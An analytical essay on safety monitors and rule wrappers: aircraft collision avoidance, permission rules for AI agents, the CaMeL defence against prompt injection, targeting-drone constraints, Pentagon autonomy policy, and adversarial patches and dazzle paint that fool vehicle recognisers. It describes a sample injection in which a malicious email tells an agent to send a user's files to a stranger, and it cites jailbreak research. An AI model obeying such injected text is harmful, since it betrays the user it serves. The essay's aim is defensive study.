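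Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to pull up. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science reports two similar cases in Nevada, in which the pilots regained consciousness during the climb and helped recover the aircraft.

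The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots, perhaps because it dates from a different time. The laboratory says that three quarters of F-16 deaths occur when a working aircraft flies into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these.

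The saves are strong evidence that the backup works in real emergencies, but they don't show how often it fails, because a count of saves leaves out the crashes the system didn't prevent and the times it took over unnecessarily. The laboratory presents the 98% as what the system could prevent, not as a result measured in service.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without the system taking over.

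To define interference precisely, engineers had to find out when an alert pilot would pull up. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers expressed the timing as the number of seconds left before a recovery would only just clear the ground, and set the limit at 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over with less time than that left, the recovery doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

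Auto GCAS therefore waits longer to pull up than it would if it were designed only to avoid the ground. The designers accepted this because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. Critics of strict guardrails fear the same reaction from users who are often blocked by mistake. The Air Force had a measured limit on false alarms nearly two decades before Auto GCAS entered service.

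The system also does nothing if a part it relies on has failed. Otherwise, faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The invented drone instead vetoes a strike whenever it can't check a condition. Both choices make sense, because a drone that holds its fire usually causes no new harm, while an F-16 that manoeuvres on bad data might crash.

### Permission rules for AI agents

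Developers can put a similar monitor between an AI agent and its tools. A tool call is a language model's request for another program to do something, such as send an email or delete a file. Ordinary software carries out the request, so it can check the request against a rule first.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's example, when an agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or make the language model reconsider, although this last response makes the rule depend on the model's learned judgement.

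The researchers tested rules on a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%.

They also gave risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs code, and report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe runs. Adding up their results by category shows where that figure probably comes from:

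| Attempts to run code | Number |
|---|---|
| All attempts after a risky instruction | 422 |
| Attempts in two categories where the agent left out the requested flaw | 58 |
| Remaining attempts | 364 |
| Flagged by a rule | 333 (91%) |
| Flagged, but harmless when the researchers looked | 58 |
| Not flagged | 31 |

So about one flag in six was a false positive. Of the 31 attempts that no rule flagged, 22 involved side channels. A side channel leaks a program's secret indirectly, for example when the program takes slightly longer if a guess is partly right. A rule that looks for dangerous commands probably finds nothing suspicious in such code.

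Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the perfect score on household hazards shows only that the rules catch hazards someone has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules from a small set of examples, they caught only 71% of the hazards. Rules adapted from earlier research kept a simulated car within the law in all eight driving scenarios, while o1's rules did so in five.

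Fixed rules can miss dangerous actions as often as a learned classifier does. This happened in Yang's test when the actions fell outside the subjects the rules were written for. Those rules blocked only actions that matched known dangerous patterns, whereas the braking rule permits a command only after a calculation shows that it is safe.

Software rules can also work from a list of what is safe. The household robot's pouring rule lets it pour water only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants. The rule would protect an appliance that its author had never heard of, but it would also stop the robot from watering a new kind of plant until someone updated the list.

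CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, labels data by source and checks each tool call against rules about those labels. Suppose an agent reads a malicious email that tells it to send the user's files to a stranger. If the agent is allowed to send email, simply banning other channels won't prevent this, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. A CaMeL rule could forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an incoming message. The check doesn't have to recognise the malicious instruction, so rewording the email would not help the attacker.

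In CaMeL, the agent's plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the language's flexible features still make it hard to guarantee where information can flow, and proposes a simpler language with limits on repetition and only plain, explicit conditions. Sha's principle applies here too, since a checker can give strong guarantees only if it is simple enough for people to verify.

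### Where the proof stops

The proof shows that a car that starts in the safe set will never hit the wall, provided the sensors measure distance and speed correctly and the car brakes as the model predicts. Engineers have to establish these conditions by other means.

Suppose rain reduces the car's maximum braking from 5 to 4, but the monitor still calculates with 5 and so starts to brake 43 metres from the wall, as before. The car now needs 51.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 30 kilometres per hour. On a dry road, a sensor that overstated the distance by three metres would also cause a crash, but at a lower speed.

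Engineers can allow for both errors by calculating with the weakest braking and the largest measurement error they expect:

$$d - 3 \ge \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

At 20 metres per second, the car must then stay at least 53 metres from the wall instead of 40. This safety margin has the same kind of drawback as those around classifiers, because on a dry road the monitor will often brake unnecessarily. It also covers only errors up to the chosen limits, so the car could still crash on ice.

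The monitor and backup must also work. Sha requires proof that they act in time and that faults in the complex component can't corrupt them.

A backup can also cause harm that the model does not include. Full braking keeps the car away from the wall, but another car may run into it from behind. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with separate monitors for the ground and for the edge of its permitted airspace. If it is about to cross both boundaries, it may avoid the ground first and leave the permitted airspace. A single system that handles both limits could search for a better manoeuvre, but would cost more and take longer to build. For AI agents, even stopping can be unsafe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in neither the old database nor the new one.

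The system must also be able to measure the forbidden state. In the household test, the simulator supplied the names of the objects. A real robot would need a learned recogniser to tell a laptop from a houseplant, and the pouring rule would fail whenever the recogniser confused them. The invented drone's class condition has the same weakness. Other prohibitions, such as "do not mislead the customer", have no obvious measurable form, and a rule that banned certain phrases instead would be a crude content filter.

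Finally, a permitted action can do harm. The transfer rule requires confirmation only if the recipient is outside the family, so an agent could send a user's entire savings to a cousin without asking. Whoever wrote the rule could add a limit on the amount, but only after thinking of the problem. A learned filter might flag such a transfer as unusual even if nobody had written a rule against it. That is a good reason to use a learned filter alongside fixed rules, provided the filter can only add vetoes and can't override the rules.

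## Which conditions of a targeting rule can a wrapper check?

A wrapper can enforce a condition only as well as it can determine whether it is met. The car in front of the wall was an easy case because its sensors could measure distance and speed. A targeting rule also contains conditions that no sensor measures.

Suppose the invented drone now flies under a slightly different rule. It may engage only an armoured vehicle, recognised with at least 90% confidence, inside a set area and time window, at least 300 metres from every protected site on a list, and with human approval. That makes six conditions:

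$$\text{permit} = \text{area} \land \text{time} \land \text{sites} \land \text{approval} \land \text{class} \land (\text{confidence} \ge 0.9)$$

The wrapper combines conditions that have already been reduced to true or false. How much anyone should trust each value depends on its source.

| Condition | Source | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Measured by positioning equipment | The position is some metres off |
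| Time | Measured by a clock | The clock is fast or slow |
| Protected sites | Supplied as a list, plus a measured distance | The list is out of date or incomplete |
| Human approval | Supplied by the operator | The operator approves a wrong target |
| Class | Learned by the recogniser | The label is wrong |
| Confidence | Learned by the recogniser | The number overstates how often the label is right |

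### What the designers can do about each error

Engineers can measure an instrument's error and allow for it. The drone calculates the target's position from its own position, the direction of its camera and the range. If the camera points one degree off, a target two kilometres away appears about 35 metres from its true place. If tests show that the total error almost never exceeds 40 metres, the wrapper can require a measured distance of at least 340 metres from each site, so that the real distance is almost always at least 300.

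That margin does not protect a clinic that is missing from the list. The wrapper can calculate the distance to every listed site correctly and still permit a strike next door to an unlisted one. It can also veto every strike once the list is more than a day old, but that check will not detect a clinic left out of a newer list.

Similarly, software can confirm that an authorised person approved this particular target within the last minute, but not that the person had good reasons.

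The wrapper checks the class condition only by comparing the recogniser's label with a list. Like the text-only guards, it never receives the picture, so it can't detect a wrong label.

### Which conditions do the work?

The following numbers are invented. A stretch of front holds 1,000 objects that the recogniser might consider. Twenty are armoured vehicles that the drone may attack, and 980 are other things, such as cars, tractors and sheds. At the 90% threshold the recogniser flags 95% of the valid targets and 1% of the other objects:

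$$20 \times 0.95 = 19 \qquad\qquad 980 \times 0.01 \approx 10$$

The class and confidence conditions together pass 19 valid targets and about 10 wrong ones. About a third of what they pass is wrong, even though the recogniser errs on only one in a hundred of the other objects, because those objects far outnumber the valid targets. For the same reason, most of a chat classifier's blocks are mistaken when harmful requests are rare. A mistaken block leaves a user without an answer, but passing the tractor as a target could kill whoever is in it.

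Now suppose the commander knows roughly where the enemy vehicles are and draws a smaller zone that contains all 20 of them and only 100 other objects. The recogniser still passes 19 valid targets, but only about one invalid one.

| Permitted area | Valid targets inside | Other objects inside | Valid targets passed | Wrong targets passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
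| Whole stretch | 20 | 980 | 19 | about 10 | 34% |
| Small zone, drawn around known positions | 20 | 100 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Small zone, drawn blindly | 2 | 98 | about 2 | 1 | 34% |

To get the second row's result over the whole stretch, the developers would have to cut the recogniser's rate of false flags from 1% to about 0.1%. That could take years, whereas a commander who knows where the enemy is can redraw a zone in minutes.

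In the last row, the commander doesn't know where the enemy is. A zone that contains a tenth of the valid targets and a tenth of the wrong ones reduces the wrong targets to one, but it also excludes 18 of the 20 valid ones, and the drone is as likely as before to be wrong about any vehicle it proposes. The area condition improved the odds in the second row because the commander used information about the enemy to set it, and the wrapper only enforced that condition.

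Even a well-drawn zone can disappoint, because the 1% is an average over very different objects. Suppose 40 of the 980 are tractors, of which the recogniser flags 20%, and it flags only 0.2% of everything else. Over the whole stretch that again makes about 10 wrong targets, eight of them tractors. If the small zone covers farmland and contains all 40 tractors, the count hardly falls:

$$40 \times 0.20 + 60 \times 0.002 \approx 8$$

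Whoever draws the zone therefore needs to know which objects the recogniser confuses with armoured vehicles, and where those objects are.

Operator approval can remove many of the remaining errors if the operator has separate information, such as a report from troops near the vehicle. That operator might reject eight of ten wrong targets, while one who sees only the same blurred image as the recogniser might reject one or two.

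In this example the measured and supplied conditions restrict attacks more than the others do, but only when people set them tightly. A commander could set a zone that covers the whole front and a window that lasts all day, and leave approvals to a tired operator who accepts every proposal. The rule would still have six conditions, but in practice whether a target was attacked would depend almost entirely on the recogniser.

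### What does 90% confidence mean?

A recogniser's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the label turns out to be right. Among all the objects it labels with a confidence of 0.9, 90% should really be what the label states:

$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

The way a recogniser produces its scores doesn't guarantee that they match how often it is right. Suppose that in a test 200 objects score above 0.9, with an average of 0.95, but only 150 of them are armoured vehicles. A wrapper that requires a score above 0.9 would pass all 200, including the 50 that are not armoured vehicles.

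Developers can repair this kind of error fairly easily. They take labelled images that the recogniser has not seen, and find a constant $T$ by which to divide every raw score $z$ before turning it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(z / T)$$

In the example, a $T$ of about 2.7 lowers an overconfident score of 0.95 to 0.75, and an object needs an original score of about 0.997 to reach a corrected 0.9. A corrected score of 0.9 then means roughly a 90% chance of being right, as the people who set the threshold assumed. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the recogniser gets no better at telling tanks from tractors.

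It keeps that meaning only while the drone meets the same mixture of objects as in the test. Say the developers calibrated the recogniser on equal numbers of armoured vehicles and other objects. An image that scores 0.95 is then 19 times as typical of an armoured vehicle as of anything else. On the whole stretch of front, and in the commander's small zone, the chance that such an object is a valid target is

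$$\frac{19 \times 20}{19 \times 20 + 980} \approx 0.28 \qquad\qquad \frac{19 \times 20}{19 \times 20 + 100} \approx 0.79$$

The same picture with the same score is probably a mistake at the first location and probably a tank at the second. Over the whole stretch, the threshold would have to be set at about 99.8% to really mean 90%. The designers could adjust for this, but somebody would have to estimate how many enemy vehicles are there, and that estimate would be another supplied input that could be wrong.

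The repair also depends on images that resemble those in the field. Many recognisers share out 100% among the classes they were trained on. With raw scores $z_i$ for each class, the confidence in class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A recogniser trained only on armoured vehicles, lorries and cars has no correct class for a combine harvester. If the harvester gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the formula gives "armoured vehicle" about 94%, which is above the threshold. The 94% means only that the harvester looks much more like an armoured vehicle than like a lorry or a car. A recogniser might make similar errors if it was trained in summer and there is snow on the ground, if it views a vehicle from an unusual height, or if the vehicle is burnt out or half hidden by a net.

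Learned components can perform much worse on unfamiliar input, as Young's text guards did, but we can't infer from those results how much worse a recogniser on a weapon would perform. Armies seldom publish such figures, and outsiders mostly can't check for themselves.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended ones. A calibration test on familiar images bears on reliability, but a recogniser can pass it and still have very little robustness.

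Designers could add a second learned program that flags unfamiliar images, but it would miss some too. The wrapper could more simply check measurable signs that the scene is familiar. If the maker tested the recogniser by day, from heights of 300 to 800 metres and without snow, the rule can require the same height, daylight and season. The drone can measure its height and look up sunrise in a table. These conditions can't prove that the recogniser is right, and a harvester in July would meet them all. They would at least keep the drone from relying on a score in circumstances that nobody has tested.

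### Surrender, wounds and proportionality

Even a perfect recogniser would not be enough, because an armoured vehicle is not always a lawful target. It could be an ambulance, or its crew might be surrendering. The law of war protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers people who clearly show that they intend to surrender, people already in enemy hands, and people too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they don't fight on or try to escape.

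A camera can't see into a tank, so the drone couldn't check a seventh condition that "nobody in the vehicle is surrendering". A condition that can't be checked counts as failed on this drone, so the drone would almost never fire. The designers could instead let the condition hold unless a program recognises a surrender, but that program would be another learned component, and it would have to find a pair of raised hands in a few pixels. A wounded soldier lying still may look just like a healthy one taking cover.

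The facts can also change before an approval expires. If an approval lasts 60 seconds, as in the earlier rule, a crew could climb out with their hands up 40 seconds after the operator approved the strike, and all six conditions would still hold. A shorter limit reduces this risk but makes the weapon harder to use. The problem mostly disappears for targets with nobody in them, such as incoming missiles, so the case for a wrapper limited to those targets is much stronger.

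Proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, is difficult for another reason. As a formula it might read

$$H \le k \times A$$

where $H$ is the expected harm to civilians, $A$ the expected military advantage and $k$ the rate of exchange between them. Software can make a rough estimate of $H$ from the weapon's blast radius and the number of people nearby. $A$ has no unit, and it depends on plans that the drone doesn't have: one tank beside a bridge may matter a great deal on the morning of a river crossing and hardly at all a week later. Nobody has agreed on a value for $k$.

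A commander can make the judgement in advance and give the wrapper a limit it can measure, such as the 300 metres. That limit will sometimes be too strict, blocking a strike 290 metres from a school that is empty on a Sunday, and sometimes too lax, permitting one beside a bus full of people because buses aren't on the list. The wrapper is enforcing the commander's rule of thumb, and the commander remains responsible for whether that rule suits the day's circumstances.

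### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known proposal for encoding the law of war in a weapon comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008), Arkin first described every behaviour of an autonomous robot that could produce a lethal response, then formulated ethical constraints on those behaviours, drawing on the Geneva Conventions.

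Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, described a prototype. The governor is a component that examines each lethal response $\rho$ before the robot carries it out. If $\rho$ belongs to the set $P_{\text{l-ethical}}$ of permissible lethal responses, it goes ahead. Otherwise the governor replaces it with the null response, which means that the robot does nothing:

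$$g(\rho) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } \rho \in P_{\text{l-ethical}} \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After a veto, the governor notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another tactic or change the mission. The governor also tells the operator which constraint the robot might have violated. It is effectively a rule wrapper, but Arkin and colleagues specify what happens after a veto, while the invented drone just keeps circling.

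Lecture slides from Tufts University list three other parts of Arkin's architecture. One, "ethical behavior control", was to shape the robot's behaviours, much as refusal training shapes a language model's answers, so the design already combined a constraint inside the system with one outside it. Another is the responsibility advisor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, discusses it and examines what follows if operators can override the system. If an operator's approval can cancel a wrapper's veto, the other five conditions are only advisory. Without that power, an outdated list entry for a clinic that moved away months ago can still block a lawful strike. An army could compromise by allowing overrides only on supplied conditions, where a person may know that the list is wrong, and by recording who ordered each override.

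Arkin's critics mostly accept that a governor would block an action the robot had identified as forbidden, but they doubt that the robot can identify it. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting*, which Lucas (2021) cites alongside Arkin's 2010 defence of the idea, the roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that autonomous targeting could breach two principles of the law of war: distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality. In the terms used here, the constraints are explicit, but most of the facts needed to apply them are learned or are judgements that nobody has managed to reduce to a measurement.

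Arkin replies that soldiers also struggle to tell whether a target is legitimate in the confusion of battle, and that future robots may do better. On this view, perfection is the wrong standard, and Arkin doesn't expect machines to reach it. Arkin answers the worry that machines would be making the decisions by arguing that a robot, like a soldier, acts only in support of a mission it has been given, so a human is still in the loop at the highest level.

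The comparison with soldiers is fair, and it would be foolish to reject a weapon that killed fewer civilians because it wasn't perfect. But the prediction that it would kill fewer depends on how well it recognises what it sees, and the prototype governor can't support that prediction. The prototype shows that the logic stops a strike after someone has entered the relevant facts. A machine with a lower error rate than a soldier could also make more errors, because it may examine more objects. A soldier who misjudges 2% of 100 objects in a day makes two mistakes, while a machine that misjudges 1% of 1,000 makes ten. The better comparison is with a soldier who has the same sensors and wrapper, because an army could use the governor to block strikes without giving up the soldier's judgement.

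### What the Pentagon requires in testing

The US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The January 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed the policy in March. In June the White House ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

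The directive comes close to requiring two of the drone's measured conditions, the limits on time and area. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

The directive does not require the approval condition. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a human can exercise that judgement when planning the mission. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version did not require a "human in the loop", and the 2023 text does not either. A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS in 2026 that a human is always in the loop. If that is true, it is a practice the Pentagon could change without changing the directive.

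Approval affects how much scrutiny the weapon receives. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review.

| How the drone gets its targets | Category under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator selects each vehicle | Semi-autonomous | No |
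| The operator permits any armoured vehicle in the zone | Autonomous | Yes |
| The operator can switch between the two | Has both modes | Yes |

The second row follows from the directive's definitions, which treat a general class, such as one model of tank, as too broad to count as a target the operator has selected. Just Security warns that some weapons that can act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A drone could thus avoid the review through an approval condition that its operators meet by pressing a button every few seconds.

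The testing rules apply in every row. Before it fields a weapon, the Department of Defense requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic trials that include a search for unexpected behaviour. The trials must show that the weapon works as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that the AI meets its design requirements for robustness and that developers can quickly reprogram it on new data.

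After a weapon passes its first operational trials, its developers must test each change to make sure it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. If a change creates a new operating state, the Pentagon's director of testing can order trials of that state and may require the whole system to repeat operational testing. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for further tests. Snow would seem to be one such change if the drone had flown in the region only in summer.

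These rules suit a recogniser well because its figures hold for only one version. If the recogniser in the example is retrained, the 95% and 1% no longer apply, and neither does the estimate of how many wrong targets the rule will pass. The proof about the braking car, by contrast, held however the learned driver was retrained.

The directive sets no pass mark. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for risks at "acceptable levels", and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds. Under the directive, minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging a target, so some errors are expected. Leaving the thresholds open is reasonable in a general policy, but if officials chose a lax one, a weapon could satisfy every testing rule and still be unsafe in a crowded area.

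A strict threshold would take a lot of testing to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the recogniser flags fewer than 0.1% of other objects, testers would have to show it about 3,000 varied ones without a single false flag. They would have to repeat this for each kind of terrain and after each retraining. The directive's requirements for quick reprogramming and renewed testing therefore conflict, most of all in a war where the enemy's vehicles look different every month.

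Some software may fall outside these rules. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and a program that ranks vehicles for a commander's staff might not count as one, even if the staff pass its ranking straight to a drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon treat such targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate testing rules, so those should still apply, but the senior officials would no longer confirm that the tests had taken place.

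Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Congress may add to the directive. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee backed a framework that stresses human judgement and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

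Good rules also need people to apply them. The directive ties AI in weapons to the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The vacancies make it less likely that anyone outside a weapon's own programme will ask how its recogniser produced a score of 0.93. Weapons may still be tested, because the military services and the director of testing have their own staff for trials.

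## How does a battlefield enemy differ from a jailbreaker?

A battlefield enemy usually gets fewer tries than a jailbreaker and learns less from each one, but has much more control over what the guarded system receives. A jailbreaker can only send text and files. An enemy can change what a drone's camera records by repainting a truck, parking it under trees, setting out plywood copies of it or waiting for fog.

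A jailbreaker wants forbidden output, while an enemy mostly wants the drone to overlook real vehicles or waste its munition on decoys. The invented drone doesn't fire if it overlooks a tank, and hitting a decoy harms nobody unless people are nearby. The enemy seldom wants a strike on civilians, but a deception can cause one, for instance when a decoy stands beside an occupied house.

### Tries, feedback and captured copies

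FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for $58 each, and the attacker could read every answer the model gave. An army that wants to test a paint scheme has to paint real trucks and drive them where enemy drones search for targets. Suppose it paints 20 trucks, leaves 20 plain, and loses three painted and six plain ones in a month. Even if the paint had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the paint's favour about 23% of the time. When a truck survives, the army also can't easily tell whether a drone failed to recognise it or no drone flew over that road.

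An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries. If one pattern in 100 works, someone who can test ten has about a 10% chance of finding one that works, while someone who can test 1,000 is almost certain to. An enemy could get from ten tries to 1,000 by capturing a drone that carries its own recogniser and practising on it in private. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, suggest that an attacker might know a recogniser completely because its developer used published software, or because the attacker got hold of a copy and reverse-engineered it. These are assumptions for their study, not reports of what an army has done.

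The table compares the two attackers on these and other points. The entries on capture, review and repair are inferences, because armies don't publish figures for them.

| | Jailbreaker | Battlefield enemy | Military risk compared with civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a try | The price of a query | A painted vehicle, perhaps its crew | Lower |
| Feedback | Reads each answer | Often can't tell why a drone flew past | Lower |
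| Access to the model | Usually through the developer's service | None, or a captured copy | Lower until a capture, then higher |
| Control of the input | Text and files | The scene itself | Higher |
| Expulsion | The developer can close the account | Nobody can ban an enemy | Higher |
| One failure | Often one step in a longer project | Can kill at once | Higher |
| Time for review | Sometimes days, after the answer | Seconds or minutes, before the strike | Higher |
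| Repair | One update reaches every user | Someone has to update each drone | Depends on how fast the enemy adapts |

The last row could favour either the battlefield enemy or the jailbreaker. To counter a new paint scheme, an army has to collect pictures of it, retrain the recogniser, test the new version and load it onto every drone. But the enemy has to repaint its trucks one at a time, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak from a website in seconds.

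### Printed patterns on real vehicles

Du and colleagues tested whether printed patterns, called adversarial patches, can make a detector miss a vehicle. They put patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector, a widely used program trained further on overhead pictures of cars. Its average confidence that a car was present fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch.

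Some of that fall may have come simply from covering part of the car. In computer tests, random patterns lowered the scores by 22% to 51%, but the outdoor test didn't include random patterns for comparison. The researchers also tested bad weather only in simulation.

Even the smallest of these reductions, a quarter, could push a score below the invented drone's threshold of 0.9. A score of 0.95 would fall to 0.71, which would still pass a threshold of 0.5. A stricter threshold makes wrong strikes rarer but also makes real vehicles easier to hide.

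A test by the research organisation RAND had the opposite result (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*). The researchers filmed a Jeep in the California desert, mostly from about 120 metres up, and found no frame in which their patterns worked as intended. The same kind of pattern worked when they inserted it digitally into the desert pictures, and printed ones had some effect in close-up phone photographs. In one digital example, changing the scale by about a tenth removed the effect.

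Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat may be overstated. But they trained their detectors with limited resources and judged some results by eye. An enemy with more money and time might do better, although the researchers suspect that making a pattern that works in a wide range of conditions would still be very difficult.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured in simulation how quickly the effect fades with height. They attacked a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel of an image to a category, through a printed decal on the vehicle. The camera was almost directly overhead:

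| Camera height | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18% |
| 40 to 50 m | 7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 4% |

Across all heights, the success rate fell from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. The decals barely affected four object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and so are closer to the drone's recogniser. The optimised decal raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points compared with another decal of the same size.

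The researchers then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. By the calculation used earlier for tests with no failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%. The simulation had predicted 12%, which is below that limit, so the test can't show whether the effect survives printing and photography. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the 13% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

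Du and colleagues got large reductions at heights where the simulated attack had nearly stopped working, so the outcome depends on the detector and the pattern as well as height. Still, if patterns generally weaken with distance, they would help least while a drone is searching from high up, which is when a truck most needs to stay hidden.

Many other "physical" tests are far from battlefield conditions. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model succeeded 66% to 73% of the time against three families of detectors, less often than in simulation. *R-PGA* (2026) used a 1:24 toy car. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success, but the researchers projected images onto small 3D-printed scenes and had few samples. *ALLUDE*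 (2026) simulated nine kinds of weather and five camera paths. Patterns that hid a car from a fixed viewpoint at noon generally became less effective as conditions changed, though two remained effective in all the weather conditions.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats the figures of Du and colleagues in its table of physical results, so it does not count as another outdoor test, although it appears to be one. Of all these studies, only Du's and Hartnett's provide separate evidence from full-size vehicles filmed from above, and their results disagree.

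### Decoys that deceived people

Armies were deceiving each other long before such patterns existed, and the clearest recent successes were against people. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a night in January 2025 at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk. Knowing that Russian troops were listening, Maurin faked a radio call from a trench they might have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner leaving a bunker to check the trench. The call had deceived the soldiers into revealing who held the position.

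Russia also launches unarmed drones that look like armed ones on radar. Maurin cites press reports that these made up about half of the drones in attacks on Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. These decoys can deplete air defences, but that doesn't show they fooled a learned classifier, because radar and its operators alone may explain the response. Maurin, whose company makes decoys, calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

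Human operators don't always fall for decoys. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Без права на ошибку* (2026) describes a Russian drone operator who sees several targets and knows that only two are real. The others are heat sources, a plywood and canvas dummy, and false radio transmitters. The Russian state owns the newspaper, which has reason to praise the operator's skill. Defense Express reported in December 2026 that Ukrainian operators had found a dummy Russian launcher left in plain view near much better hidden equipment.

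### Deceptions aimed at machines

The best evidence that a simple trick confuses machines comes from the car tyres that Russia began laying across the wings of parked bombers in 2023. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. Moore gave no failure rate and did not say that any weapon had missed because of the tyres.

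In mid-2026 Russian trucks appeared with black-and-white stripes and swirls. The paint makes a truck more conspicuous to people, so it was probably meant to confuse software. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that the trucks no longer look like the images developers used to train the classifier. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, reports that Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, but that developers would need thousands of pictures of painted vehicles to retrain the classifier.

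Nobody has published figures on whether the striped paint works. Infrared cameras may be unaffected, and Newdick points out that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends on the sensors, the algorithms and how the drone combines ordinary cameras with thermal ones.

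A person may also see the truck before the strike. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that operators of the US-made Hornet drone can confirm or change the targets its software picks. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, said strikes are "always authorized by a human". Human approval protects against a false target if the operator notices the mistake, but it doesn't help when the software never shows the operator a real truck.

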